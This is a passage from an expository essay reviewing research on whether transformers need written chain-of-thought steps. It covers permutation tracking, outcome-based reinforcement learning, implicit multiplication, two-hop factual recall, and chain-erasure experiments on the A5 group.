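On the dial task, the models were almost perfect at length 160, 32 times the training length. On the cup task, they worked only up to a small multiple of the training length. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to how well the models learn to find the right instruction. Suppose the cup should move from place 2 to place 5. Of the 120 possible shuffles, 24 do this, so a model that attends to the wrong shuffle will sometimes still write the right step, and training then does less to correct where it attends. This imprecision is harmless on a short list, but a long one has many more wrong instructions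 to draw attention away.

On longer lists, the models' attention to the correct shuffle did weaken towards the end, while on the dial it stayed fairly even. The explanation for this difference looks incomplete. A random shuffle moves the cup to the right place one time in five, and a random turn of the dial moves the pointer to the right position one time in six. These rates seem too close to account for such a large gap. The number of instructions may matter more, since the cup models had to learn 120 and the dial models only six.

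*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports similar trouble with a different chain format. Models were harder to train on five-item permutations than on the odd-or-even problem or evaluating logical formulas, and their results depended more on the random starting weights. On lists of length 50, the models struggled to retrieve the right labels from the text. Accuracy was still improving as training went on, so the models may simply have needed more training.

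Huang and colleagues got their cup models to handle longer lists by training them on chains the models had written themselves. The model trained on lists of five wrote chains for lists of ten, and they trained it further on those chains without supplying any correct answers. They repeated this at lengths 20 and 40. The final model was almost perfect at length 160, as good as the dial model. This works because a model that is reliable on lists slightly longer than those it was trained on can produce mostly correct examples for the next round.

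They also proved that this kind of training succeeds for a simplified transformer whose attention and other weights learn in separate phases. The proof shows that gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights a little at a time to reduce errors, can find suitable weights, whereas the earlier theorems showed only that such weights exist.

### Steps that nobody demonstrated

In all these experiments, the models started from correct chains supplied to them. Developers of reasoning models often use reinforcement learning instead. The model writes freely, a program scores the result, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The model DeepSeek-R1 learned to write detailed chains from rewards for correct final answers.

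Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, asked how a reward that doesn't depend on the steps can teach a model to write useful ones. Their task presents two chains of numbered points as a jumbled list of links. Suppose the links are 5→8, 3→6, 2→5, 1→4, 7→2 and 6→1, and the starting point is 7. The model must name the last point in the chain containing 7. Following the links from 7 gives 2, then 5, then 8, so the answer is 8.

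It's easy to narrow the answer to 4 or 8, since no link leaves either of them. The hard part is telling which one the links from 7 lead to. Ran-Milo and colleagues translated the cup problem into this task to prove that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, no transformer of fixed depth can always solve the task in one pass. A transformer with only one layer can solve it by writing out steps.

The model writes one point after another until it writes one of the two ends. It gets a reward of 1 for the right end and 0 for the wrong one, whatever it wrote on the way, so it could get full reward by wandering back and forth along the correct chain for thousands of steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that training still leads the model to follow the links directly, provided that some training examples are easy, meaning they start within a fixed distance of the end.

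Easy examples are important because an untrained model rarely follows a long chain to its end. Suppose it has a 20% chance at each step of jumping to an unrelated point, after which it is equally likely to finish at either end. If it starts 30 steps from the end, it has at most about a 1 in 800 chance of getting there without a jump. Nearly all of its rewards are then determined by chance, and choosing its steps slightly better hardly changes them. If it starts two steps from the end, a slightly stronger tendency to follow the links brings noticeably more reward. Once the model has learned to follow a link near the end of a chain, it can follow one anywhere, because the operation is the same.

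If every training example starts at least some fixed fraction of the chain away from the end, however, the proof shows that the model behaves almost exactly as it did before training, even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

The positive result assumes a one-layer transformer with simplified attention and a slight initial preference for following links forwards rather than backwards. The proof therefore explains how reward strengthens this preference, but not where it comes from. In experiments, Ran-Milo and colleagues started from tiny random weights instead of assuming the preference. With chains of four or eight points, the models got every test example right, almost always by the direct route. With chains of twelve, they got 99.3% right, and 94.2% by the direct route. The models could write at most one token more than the number of points in a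 chain, which left little room for indirect routes.

Another model was trained only on examples that needed at most four steps. It was then tested on examples that needed up to eleven, and it solved all of them by the direct route.

The steps in these small models are also readable. The model writes the names of points from the question in the order the links connect them, and it finds each link by looking for the point it has just written. A larger network could in principle have used a private code, like the bird names in the earlier example, but a one-layer model that looks up links by their endpoints has little scope for one.

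Ran-Milo and colleagues then moved to language models with three billion parameters (adjustable weights), already trained on large amounts of ordinary text. Each problem in the new task was a shuffled set of equations in 15 variables, each worth 0 or 1, and the model had to find the value of one of them. A typical equation defined one variable as the sum of two others, with 2 counting as 0. In the hardest problems, the longest chain of dependent steps had 14 steps. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format.

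| Training problems | Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on the hardest problems | Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy on the hardest problems |
|---|---|---|
| Hardest only | 52.9% | 50.2% |
| All levels of difficulty | 96.2% | 99.3% |
| Easier levels only | 91.6% | 98.6% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the models trained only on the hardest problems learned almost nothing. Variety alone doesn't explain the improvement. When Qwen trained on three difficulty levels that were all close to the hardest, it again scored 52.9%, compared with 96.8% for three levels spread from easy to hard.

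Ran-Milo and colleagues had GPT-5.1 classify 100 of the trained Qwen model's correct solutions to problems whose relevant variables formed a single chain. In 98 of them, Qwen had traced the dependencies back from the target to a known value and then computed forwards. Nobody had shown it this method for these problems during reinforcement learning, but its earlier training text may well have contained similar worked solutions, and the prompt told it to show its reasoning. Classifying the solutions can confirm that they describe a sound method, but not that the model needed to write the steps to reach the answer.

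## Arithmetic and multi-hop questions answered without written steps

The trained Qwen model wrote sound solutions, but it might have reached the same answers without them. To test whether models need written steps, researchers have made them answer immediately, mostly on arithmetic and on questions that require combining two or more facts. The models have often failed badly. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, reported that GPT-4 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 77% of the time when it wrote out its working and 4% when it didn't.

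Integer multiplication is in TC0, the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits with majority gates can solve. A multi-hop question needs one look-up for each fact it joins, however many facts the model knows. The number of look-ups depends on the form of the question, so the depth needed doesn't grow with the input. A model's failure at these tasks without written steps therefore doesn't show that it ran out of serial depth or that the steps are necessary in principle.

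### Columns and carries

Take 347 × 256. Multiply every digit of one number by every digit of the other, which gives nine products, and add up the products that belong in the same column:

| Column | Products | Sum | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 |
| Tens | 7×5 + 4×6 | 59 | 4 | 63 | 3 |
| Hundreds | 7×2 + 4×5 + 3×6 | 52 | 6 | 58 | 8 |
| Thousands | 4×2 + 3×5 | 23 | 5 | 28 | 8 |
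| Ten thousands | 3×2 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

The answer is 88,832. The nine products don't depend on one another, so a circuit can compute them all at once, and majority gates can add up each column at a fixed depth.

A circuit can work out all the carries in parallel, even though the 6 carried into the hundreds column depends on the 4 carried into the tens. A simpler sum, 2,996 + 1,005, shows how. A carry reaches the thousands column if some column to its right adds up to 10 or more and every column in between adds up to 9 and so passes the carry along. Here the ones add up to 11, and the tens and hundreds add up to 9 each. A circuit can test this condition for every column at the same time, so its depth stays the same for numbers of any length. Multiplication involves adding many rows instead of two, which takes majority gates, but the depth is still fixed.

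In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved that, if TC0 differs from NC1, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can evaluate nested arithmetic expressions modulo 7 at every length in a single pass. To evaluate ((2 + 3) × 4 − 1) × 2 this way, one keeps only the remainder after division by 7 at each step, getting 5, then 6, then 5, then 3. Most people would find this less work than 347 × 256.

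Their proof translates logical formulas into arithmetic. One way is to write 1 for "true" and 0 for "false", and turn "x and y" into x × y, "not x" into 1 − x, and "x or y" into 1 − (1 − x) × (1 − y). If A is true and B and C are false, the formula "(A or B) and not C" becomes (1 − (1 − 1) × (1 − 0)) × (1 − 0), which equals 1, so the formula is true. Evaluating logical formulas is as hard as any problem in NC1, so evaluating arithmetic expressions must be at least as hard.

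*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) contains a similar result for questions shaped like a tree, where the answer to each part depends on the answers to smaller parts. For some shapes of tree, about log n layers are enough for a question of size n, but a constant number is not, assuming the same conjecture. These problems are serial because the nesting can keep getting deeper, regardless of the size of the numbers.

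### Taking the steps away a little at a time

Deng and colleagues wanted models to keep the accuracy that written steps bring without writing the steps. They started with GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model with 117 million parameters, and trained it to write partial products before its answer. For 12 × 34, the chain contained 48 and 360. They then deleted the first token of every chain in the training data, trained the model further, and repeated this until only the question and the answer were left. Each deletion left the rest of the chain in place, so the model had to do only a little more of the computation internally.

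The deletions made training unstable because each one suddenly changed what the model had to produce. Deng and colleagues reset part of the training algorithm's stored state after each deletion, and occasionally removed a few tokens early to make the next stage less abrupt. The original chain for two nine-digit numbers was 246 tokens long.

| Digits in each number | Answers only | Steps written out | Steps gradually removed |
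|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 100% | 99% |

The network in the last column is the same as in the "answers only" column and has the same number of layers, so a shortage of layers can't explain why ordinary training failed. Deng and colleagues distinguish two ways written steps can help a model: by giving it more to learn from during training, and by giving it somewhere to put intermediate results when it answers. On multiplication up to nine digits, GPT-2 Small needed the steps only during training.

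A model can fail without written steps because of how it was trained, even if it has enough layers. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) describes training a model to imitate the internal states of another model that writes its steps. On five-digit numbers, this earlier method raised the accuracy of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, from 2% to 96%, but GPT-2 Small, which has 12, reached only 10%. Those results could reasonably have suggested that 12 layers were too few, but six months later the gradual method took GPT-2 Small to 95%.

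The gradual method has limits too. GPT-2 Small still needed some written steps for eleven-digit numbers, but it got more than 70% right with enough steps removed to make it four times as fast. Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining need for steps to the model's limited capacity, which could mean too few layers, too little width, or both. A better training method might also have let the model do without written steps, as one did for five digits.

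On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, the gains were smaller. Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, scored 68% with written steps, 38% when trained on answers only, and 51% after training that gradually removed the steps. Word problems vary more than multiplication problems, and a model has to work out which calculation to do before doing it.

The multiplying model does, in a sense, write something down. The product of two nine-digit numbers has up to 18 digits, and the model writes them one at a time, starting with the ones, and can read each digit before it produces the next. The digits already written can help it work out the carries. In the example above, suppose a model has written 3 in the tens place and can work out that the products in that column add up to 59. The carry into the column was less than 10, so it must have been 4, which makes the total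 63 and the carry to the hundreds 6. Whether or not GPT-2 uses its digits this way, it has up to 18 passes to finish the answer, and each can build on the ones before.

### Why ordinary training fails at multiplication

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) studied why training on questions and answers doesn't find the right weights even when they exist. They used the smallest case they could find in which gradually removing the written steps works and ordinary training doesn't, which was four-digit multiplication in a two-layer transformer trained from random weights. Gradual removal brought the model to 100% accuracy, so two layers can be enough for this problem. Ordinary training left it at about 1%, and a 12-layer model trained the same way did no better.

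They then looked inside the successful model. In its first layer, attention picks out pairs of digits, one from each number, and the model stores information about their product at various positions in the text. Before the model writes each digit of the answer, second-layer attention goes to the positions that hold the products for that column. This is close to the parallel method in the table above.

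The two-layer model trained on answers alone first learned the ones, the tens and the leading digit, and then the hundreds. It never learned to predict the other four digits of the eight-digit answer reliably. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but hardly ever the whole product.

The middle digits of a product are hard because they depend on many single-digit products. In 347 × 256, the ones digit depends on only one of the nine, while the hundreds digit depends on six, through its own column and the carries. Bai and colleagues think that ordinary training gets stuck where the model gets the easy digits right and small changes to its weights no longer improve the others.

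To test this, they gave the model a second task during training. At every digit of the answer, a simple read-out from its second layer had to predict the column's total including the carry, which in the example would be 42, 63, 58, 28 and 8. Both the digit and the next carry follow from that number. With this second task, the two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without any chain of thought. Its training still supplied the intermediate results, so the experiment resembles Li and colleagues' hint condition.

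Amiri and colleagues found the same weakness in the middle digits when they trained small transformers on binary numbers. The models failed to generalise without a chain and succeeded at every tested length with one. They also proved that simplified transformers, in which each attention unit looks at only one position, need a chain whose length grows at least in proportion to N to produce the middle digit of a product of two N-digit numbers. A chain that follows the school method takes about N² steps, but one that uses a method based on the Fourier transform takes about N log N.

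For transformers of that kind, multiplication requires written steps in principle. Amiri and colleagues expect attempts to shorten chains by gradually removing steps to hit this limit, and the trouble at eleven digits would fit their prediction. But the theorem concerns numbers of unlimited length, and real attention can spread over many positions. Amiri and colleagues note that other theoretical transformers, with attention that spreads and numbers of unlimited precision, can express multiplication without written steps.

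*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) overstates a theorem by treating it as proof that no transformer of any size can tell whether a number of items is odd or even. The theorem assumes attention to a single position, and extending it to ordinary attention requires further assumptions.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes this apparent limit of transformers largely to writing the problem in a line, where digits that must be combined can be far apart. If one lays out the products in a grid, as people do on paper, each calculation involves only neighbouring digits, and a model with 321 parameters can multiply by repeating one local operation. However, this repetition lets the small model do a form of serial work that a single pass through a fixed stack of layers cannot.

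### Two facts about strangers

A pocket calculator can do arithmetic, so multi-hop questions are a better place to look for inference as philosophers usually understand it. The two-hop question "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" names neither John Lennon nor Yoko Ono. To answer it, one has to recall that Lennon performed the song and that Ono was his wife, and combine the two facts.

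A correct answer is weak evidence of multi-hop reasoning, because the model has probably read pages that mention both the song and Yoko Ono. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing people. They created 693 triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For example, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

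For 450 of the triplets, Balesni and colleagues trained models on both facts and on the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered once with the intermediate step and once without. These examples showed the models how to answer such questions. For the other 243, they trained the models only on the two separate facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test. They worded every question and answer in 30 ways so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences. This made 68,580 training examples in all.

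Balesni and colleagues tested two open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and two from OpenAI, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. All four could recall the separate facts, and they answered new two-hop questions well when they could write out the steps, as in "The person Russ is married to, Hay, was born in Showing". When they had to name the city straight away, their accuracy was at chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also measure the probability given to the right city. It was about the same as for a city taken from another question, so these models weren't close to the right answer either.

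One possible explanation is that the facts were in the wrong layers. Information only moves from lower layers to higher ones, so if a model retrieves marriages in layer 20 and birthplaces in layer 10, it retrieves Hay's name too late to retrieve where Hay was born. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't fully explain the failure, because if facts landed in random layers, about half of the pairs would be in a workable order and accuracy would be near 50%. They still tested the idea by training Llama's lower layers on the marriages and a higher group of layers on the birthplaces, but the model couldn't answer even then.

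They also tried to force the first step with extra training. When the model read a phrase like "Russ's spouse", the training pushed its internal state at layer 10 (of 32) towards the state that stands for Hay. The model learned to do this for the couples it trained on but not for new ones, and its two-hop accuracy didn't improve.

Two changes to the set-up removed what had looked like a firm limit on what a model can do without written steps.

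The first change put both facts about a couple in the same training document, or listed them in the prompt among facts about ten other couples. Llama then did better than chance without writing any reasoning steps. The training version is weak evidence that the model combines facts, because a document that mentions Russ and then Showing can teach the model to connect the two directly. In the prompt version, the model can use attention to get both facts from the prompt, so it doesn't have to recall either.

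In the more telling of the two changes, Balesni and colleagues kept one invented fact and replaced the other with a real one. They taught Llama that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, and then asked what year her favourite language was released. Nadia doesn't exist, so the answer can't have appeared in any text Llama was trained on. They used 17 sets of about 20 invented facts, on this and other subjects. Llama recalled the invented facts more than 99% of the time and the real ones about 65% of the time. Without written steps, it answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly, where chance was close to zero.

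If Llama had combined the facts every time it knew both, it would have scored around 65%. It scored roughly a third of that, which is unreliable but enough to show that a language model can combine two separately learned facts without writing out any steps. Balesni and colleagues say the result surprised them, and they don't explain why one real fact makes such a difference.

They also asked 19 commercial and open models two-hop questions about the real world. Models did better with written steps than without them, and the gap may have been narrower for larger models. The newest of these models came out in April 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones. They left out models trained to reason at length, because researchers can't always stop those models from writing steps.

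### Why knowing both facts is not enough

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) offers a likely explanation for the difference. The researchers trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 made-up facts about 2,000 items and on 273,600 two-hop questions. The questions left out 5% of the facts, so the model learned those facts only on their own.

The model learned to answer new two-hop questions if its training had included other two-hop questions that used the same second fact. Similar training on the first fact mattered little, though the model learned more slowly without it. If the second fact had appeared in training only on its own, the model's accuracy stayed near chance however long training continued.

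Zhang and colleagues explain this by what the upper layers learn to do. When the model answers a question about a single fact, its lower layers find the answer and its upper layers only turn it into an output. In a two-hop question, the lower layers find the intermediate item, and the upper layers then have to look up a fact about it, which they can't do because they have only ever turned that fact into an output.

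They supported this by measuring how well a simple linear formula could predict the state of the top layer from the state of layer 5. For single facts, the prediction was almost perfect, as one would expect if the layers in between weren't doing much. For two-hop questions, it was much less accurate.

Their remedy was to make the model use the same four layers twice. Anything these layers can look up on the first run, they can also look up on the second. The results for the looped model were:

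| First fact practised? | Second fact practised? | Ordinary model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | perfect | 100% |
| No | Yes | improved late in training | 97% |
| Yes | No | near chance | 97% |
| No | No | near chance | 84% |

Both models apply eight layers in sequence, but the looped one uses each layer twice, so it has fewer separate weights. Since it has no extra depth, a lack of depth can't have caused the original failure. With real facts from Wikidata, a public database, and a design based on Llama, the looped model was less accurate but still answered 74% of questions correctly when only the second fact was unpractised, and 62% when both were. Training the upper layers of an ordinary model directly on the missing facts, in the internal form those layers would receive, also helped a great deal.

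This account fits what happened to Russ and Hay. The models had been trained on Hay's birthplace only as a standalone fact, so they had no practice recalling it as the second fact in a chain, and this is the condition in which they fail. Llama, by contrast, probably had to recall facts about Scala many times during pretraining, when the text referred to the language indirectly. That would explain why a real second fact helped, but it remains a guess because Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on Llama.

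It would also explain why moving the birthplaces to higher layers didn't work. The higher layers had learned where Hay was born from questions that contained the name "Hay", but in the two-hop question they had to start from what the lower layers produced for "Russ's spouse". Balesni and colleagues had suggested that a model might represent Hay differently as the answer to the first step than as the starting point of the second. Zhang and colleagues measured this in their own models by comparing the state for the middle item at layer 5 with the state for its written name at layer 1. On a scale where 1 means that the two states point in the same direction, the ordinary model scored about 0 and the looped one 0.81.

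A model that writes "Hay" avoids the problem because the name goes back into the first layer as input, in the same form in which the model learned about Hay's birthplace. So a written step can help by changing the form of an intermediate result, even when the model has plenty of layers left.

### More hops

In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest GPT-2 design from random weights on facts about 500 invented people linked by 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". The model had to answer questions of up to four hops, such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of the advisor of the teacher of Jennifer?", without writing out intermediate steps.

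The model learned to answer multi-hop questions without written steps, but each extra hop took far more training. After training on 20,000 two-hop questions, it got 99.9% of new ones right. Three hops took ten times as many questions, and four hops took a hundred times as many, or two million. With one million, four-hop accuracy was still only 6.3%. With half as many people and relations, three hops took five times as many questions as two hops, and four hops took twenty times as many.

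Yao and colleagues think that questions with more hops require more training examples because there are more possible combinations of relations. With 20 relations, there are 400 ways to choose two in order and 160,000 ways to choose four. When they allowed only one relation in each of the first two places, the original 20,000 questions were enough for four hops. They take this as evidence that the extra examples are needed because of the variety of questions, not the number of facts to combine. A simpler explanation may be that, because every question began with the same two relations, the model learned where they lead for each of the 100 people a question can start from, and treated the two hops as one.

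Training the model on two-hop questions first, then three-hop and then four-hop ones, also cut the number of four-hop questions it needed from a hundred times the original number to five times. Mixing easy and hard questions from the start helped much less. Ran-Milo and colleagues' models, which wrote out their steps, had also needed easy problems to learn hard ones.

Yao and colleagues found that the trained model represents the people in the chain in order, with earlier hops in lower layers. They replaced the internal state at a given layer with one from a question that differed at only one hop. Changing the first hop had the largest effect in the first layer, and changing the second hop had the largest effect in the second and third. They conclude that the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the number of hops, and support this with a theorem.

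The theorem sets only a weak limit. A transformer with L layers, H attention units in each layer, d numbers at each position and p bits for each number can answer every k-hop question only if L is at least k/(8pdH). For the smallest GPT-2, with 12 attention units per layer, 768 numbers at each position and 16 bits for each number, 8pdH is about 1.2 million, so the limit rules out a 12-layer model only when the questions have over 14 million hops. The theorem also assumes that where the model directs its attention doesn't depend on which person the question is about.

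The proof is more about how much information the model can pass on than about how many steps it must do in order. In these questions, the model reads the relations, such as "the teacher of the instructor of", before it reaches the name. Its results for the relations have to fit into the internal numbers that it can pass on to the last few tokens. If the relations can combine in more ways than those numbers can distinguish, the model will confuse some of the combinations. A wider model can pass on more, so extra width can make up for having fewer layers, which it couldn't do if the limit were on sequential steps.

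### Telling bad training from too few layers

The clearest evidence that a failure comes from training is a network with the same number of layers that succeeds. Deng and colleagues trained such networks to multiply numbers of up to nine digits, and Zhang and colleagues trained them to answer two-hop questions. Yao and colleagues achieved four hops by changing only the order of the training examples. Models trained in the usual way need written steps for these tasks, but better training can remove the need.

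When no better training method is known, it is hard to tell why a model fails without written steps. GPT-2 Small may have too few layers to compute eleven-digit products, or it may only need a better training method. The same uncertainty applies to Mistral's gap on school word problems.

If a model instead fails because it has too few layers, it should do well on problems up to some length and fail on longer ones. Adding layers should raise that length, and adding data or width should have little effect. Merrill and Sabharwal found roughly this pattern with the cup problem. If the conjecture is right, models should show the same pattern as expressions become more deeply nested.

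Multi-hop questions should also need written steps if the number of hops can keep growing. Suppose there are only five people, and each relation assigns every person a different one of the five. Then asking for the teacher of the boss of the neighbour of Jennifer, and so on through a long list, is the same task as following one cup through a list of shuffles. But the questions people ask have two or three hops, like Boghossian's inference from last night's rain to this morning's wet streets, and a model with enough layers and the right training could answer those without writing anything. The problems that require written steps in principle are much longer and more mechanical than the inferences philosophers usually start from.

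## What happens when the content of the steps is removed

Experimenters can also test whether a model needs its steps by letting it write them, replacing them with other text, such as a row of dots, and then forcing an answer. If the model still answers correctly, it didn't need the steps. If it fails, it may have needed them, or the odd text may have disrupted its answer.

In a September 2026 preprint, He and colleagues prove how far accuracy has to fall on certain tasks, which gives experimenters a number to compare their results with.

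### The ceiling of a task

The proofs about the cup problem leave open whether a single pass could get nearly all lists right. He and colleagues close this gap by asking for the best possible accuracy. The *ceiling* of a task is the highest accuracy, averaged over the inputs, that any fixed-depth circuit of polynomial size can reach on it, with majority gates allowed. The limits on depth and size have to be fixed before the inputs get longer. Otherwise a big enough circuit could store every answer for any given length, and every ceiling would be 100%.

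They distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is *inherently serial*, in Li and colleagues' sense, if no such family of circuits gets every input right.
- It is *average-case serial* if the ceiling stays below 100% by some fixed margin once the inputs are long enough.
- It is *maximally serial* if the ceiling is no better than guessing, apart from an amount that vanishes as the inputs grow.

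How much a model needs the written steps depends on the inputs as well as the problem. Suppose that in nearly every list of shuffles, only three entries move any cups. A shallow circuit (one of fixed depth and polynomial size) can find those three and combine them, so the highest accuracy possible without written steps is close to 100%. The task is still inherently serial, because a shallow circuit can't solve the rare lists with many real shuffles.

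The main test case is A5, the set of 60 rearrangements of five cups that one can make with an even number of swaps. The model reads n of these, chosen at random, and has to name the single rearrangement that results from applying them in order. Guessing succeeds 1 time in 60, or 1.67%. A5 avoids a shortcut that exists with all 120 rearrangements, where a circuit can double its chances by counting the rearrangements that take an odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the answers.

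He and colleagues show that A5 is maximally serial if a slightly stronger form of the conjecture that TC0 differs from NC1 holds. Their argument uses an idea that goes back to a 2013 paper by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola. A circuit that did noticeably better than guessing on random lists could help to solve every list, because any list can be turned into a random one. A random rearrangement followed by its reverse goes between each two neighbours, which changes nothing overall. One more random rearrangement goes at each end, and every original entry is merged with the pieces next to it. The resulting list is completely random, but anyone who knows what was added at the ends can use its answer to work out the answer to the original list.

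One can give the circuit many such disguises of the same list at once. Its mistakes follow a pattern that doesn't depend on the original list, so comparing the tally of its answers with a stored copy of that pattern identifies the right answer. All of this takes a fixed depth, so the result would be a shallow circuit that is right on every list, which the conjecture rules out.

### Three theorems

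A fixed number of forward passes still amounts to a shallow circuit, even with shallow processing between them. He and colleagues derive three theorems from this, which hold regardless of how the model was trained.

First, erasing the chain lowers accuracy to the ceiling or below. The model may have used thousands of passes to write its chain, but they can't affect the answer if the replacement doesn't depend on what it wrote. The answer then comes from only a shallow procedure that produces the replacement and one pass that processes it. Together, these can do no better than chance on A5.

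According to the second theorem, no shallow computation can write a successful chain, or even a close imitation of one. Suppose a shallow circuit produced chains much like the model's. Replacing the model's chains with these would count as erasing, so accuracy would fall to the ceiling. But such close imitations could hardly change accuracy. The imitations must therefore differ from the real chains by at least the gap between the model's accuracy and the ceiling. He and colleagues measure this difference as the largest gap, over all sets of chains, between the probability that the model produces a chain in the set and the probability that the circuit does. If a model scores 90% on A5, the difference must average at least 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1.

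This strengthens the earlier argument that a model couldn't have settled the final order of the cups before writing its steps. It also couldn't have settled the chain in a few passes and then copied it out. The theorem does allow for padding, meaning any part of a chain that a shallow computation could fill in from the rest. Such a part contributes nothing to the accuracy above the ceiling.

The third theorem is that one pass can read off the answer once the chain is finished. This follows almost immediately, because the model itself gets its answer that way. All the serial work is therefore done by the time the chain ends.

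Checking a chain can also take a much shallower circuit than writing it. In the cup problem, a circuit can compare every line with the one before it in parallel and then test whether all the comparisons came out right, but the same circuit could not have produced the lines. He and colleagues apply this to models that grade another model's reasoning in a single pass. Such a grader can check a chain only if each step follows from a few earlier ones by shallow computation.

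### Small models with their chains erased

He and colleagues trained transformers with two, four and eight layers from random weights on A5 and three comparison tasks. One uses a dial with 60 positions, and each instruction turns it by some amount. Another combines the 12 even rearrangements of four cups with a five-position dial, also giving 60 possible results. The order of the instructions matters in that task, but a shallow circuit can still solve it.

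Some models learned to write the running result after each instruction. Others learned to answer in one pass, with the same kind of hints that Li and colleagues used. With four layers and lists of 128 instructions, the results were as follows:

| Task | Guessing | Ceiling | With the chain | Chain erased | Trained without a chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial with 60 positions | 1/60 | 1 | 1 | about 1/60 | about 1 |
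| Four cups and a dial | 1/60 | 1 | 1 | about 1/60 | about 1/4 |
| Five cups, all 120 rearrangements | 1/120 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/120 | about 1/60 |
| Five cups, 60 rearrangements (A5) | 1/60 | 1/60 | 1 | about 1/60 | about 1/60 |

On A5, the models with a chain got every test list right at all lengths up to 128. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy was between 1.48% and 1.88%, no better than guessing.

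Reinforcement learning didn't change this. He and colleagues first trained models on correct chains for lists of 32, but stopped while accuracy was well short of perfect. When they started from perfect models, every answer earned the full reward, so training had nothing to improve. They then rewarded the models only for correct final answers, using three algorithms. The models ended at 71% to 80% accuracy with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them.

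On the dial, erasing the chains would have been misleading on its own. Models that had learned to write chains were reduced to guessing without them, as on A5, but other models with the same number of layers solved the dial in one pass. Erasing a chain shows what a particular model had come to rely on, but training a model to answer in one pass is a better way to find out what one pass can do.

Even training models without a chain can mislead. On the task with four cups and a dial, models trained this way worked out the part of the answer that counting can provide, which left four candidates, and then guessed among them. A shallow circuit could compute the whole answer, but the models never learned it. Without a proof that such a circuit exists, one might easily have concluded that the task was partly serial.

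### How far one pass can get

He and colleagues also measured how far into a list a model without a chain keeps track, by counting the instructions before its accuracy on the running result first dropped below 90%. On A5, two-layer models tracked about 8 rearrangements, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. For the two- and four-layer models, these numbers stayed about the same regardless of the list's total length.

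They describe this limit as the number of sequential steps that one pass can perform, which can't be quite right. If each layer applied one rearrangement to the result of the layer below, eight layers would track only eight rearrangements. To reach 110, the model must be combining rearrangements in groups, as the helpers did with the cups. Still, the limit rises with the number of layers, as one would expect if depth is the problem.

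Another experiment fits the theory less well. He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write only every second running result, or every fourth, and so on. Accuracy was no better than guessing unless the chain recorded every result. Lack of depth can't explain this, since a four-layer model without any chain had tracked about 30 rearrangements, and here each written step had to combine only two in the easiest case. The theorems don't predict the failure either, because a chain half as long as the list still grows with the list. The more likely cause is training, as it was for multiplication, because a model trained without the skipped results may not learn to compute them.

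### Reasoning models on the same problem in words

To test larger models, He and colleagues put A5 into words. The prompt describes an object with 60 named orientations, such as "Upright-North", lists the rotations to apply, and includes a table showing where each rotation leads from every orientation. They tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving each one 200 problems at every length. The models could write up to 2,048 tokens before they had to answer.

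Without a chain, no model got more than 3% right at any length. With one, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, got 62% right for four rotations and 29% for eight. It was also the best of the four models at both lengths. Taken alone, this looks like a striking confirmation. But the researchers gave the models comparison tasks as well, and the results for Qwen3-32B, with its chain and with filler of the same length, were:

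| Task | Ceiling | Length 4 | Length 8 | Length 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | guessing | 62% / 1% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Dial with 60 positions | 100% | 60% / 1% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| Four cups and a dial | 100% | 65% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% |
| Odd or even number of flips | 100% | 64% / 56% | 72% / 44% | 91% / 48% |
| Counting marked items | 100% | 99% / 97% | 97% / 38% | 97% / 17% |

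The loss was about the same on the dial as on A5. He and colleagues report that they had wrongly expected almost no loss on the dial, on the task with four cups and a dial, or on counting. They conclude that the models work through all three 60-result tasks one instruction at a time and don't use the shortcuts that two of the tasks allow. These losses don't contradict the theorems, which limit how well a model can do without its chain but not how badly. They do mean that a drop in accuracy can't show that a task is serial. The preprint's conclusion that all the results match the theorems' predictions exactly is too strong for these tests.

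The small two-layer models tracked about eight rotations without a chain, so Qwen3-32B's failure at four can't be due to a lack of layers. It had probably never learned to combine entries from a table of unfamiliar names in a single pass. The model needed the steps in practice, but at this length the experiment gives no evidence that they were necessary in principle.

He and colleagues link the decline on longer lists to their second theorem, because the token limit stayed the same while the lists grew. But 2,048 tokens are more than enough to write down 16 orientations. Accuracy on the dial fell even faster, so the models probably used up their tokens on long-winded explanations or made mistakes with the table.

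### Competition mathematics

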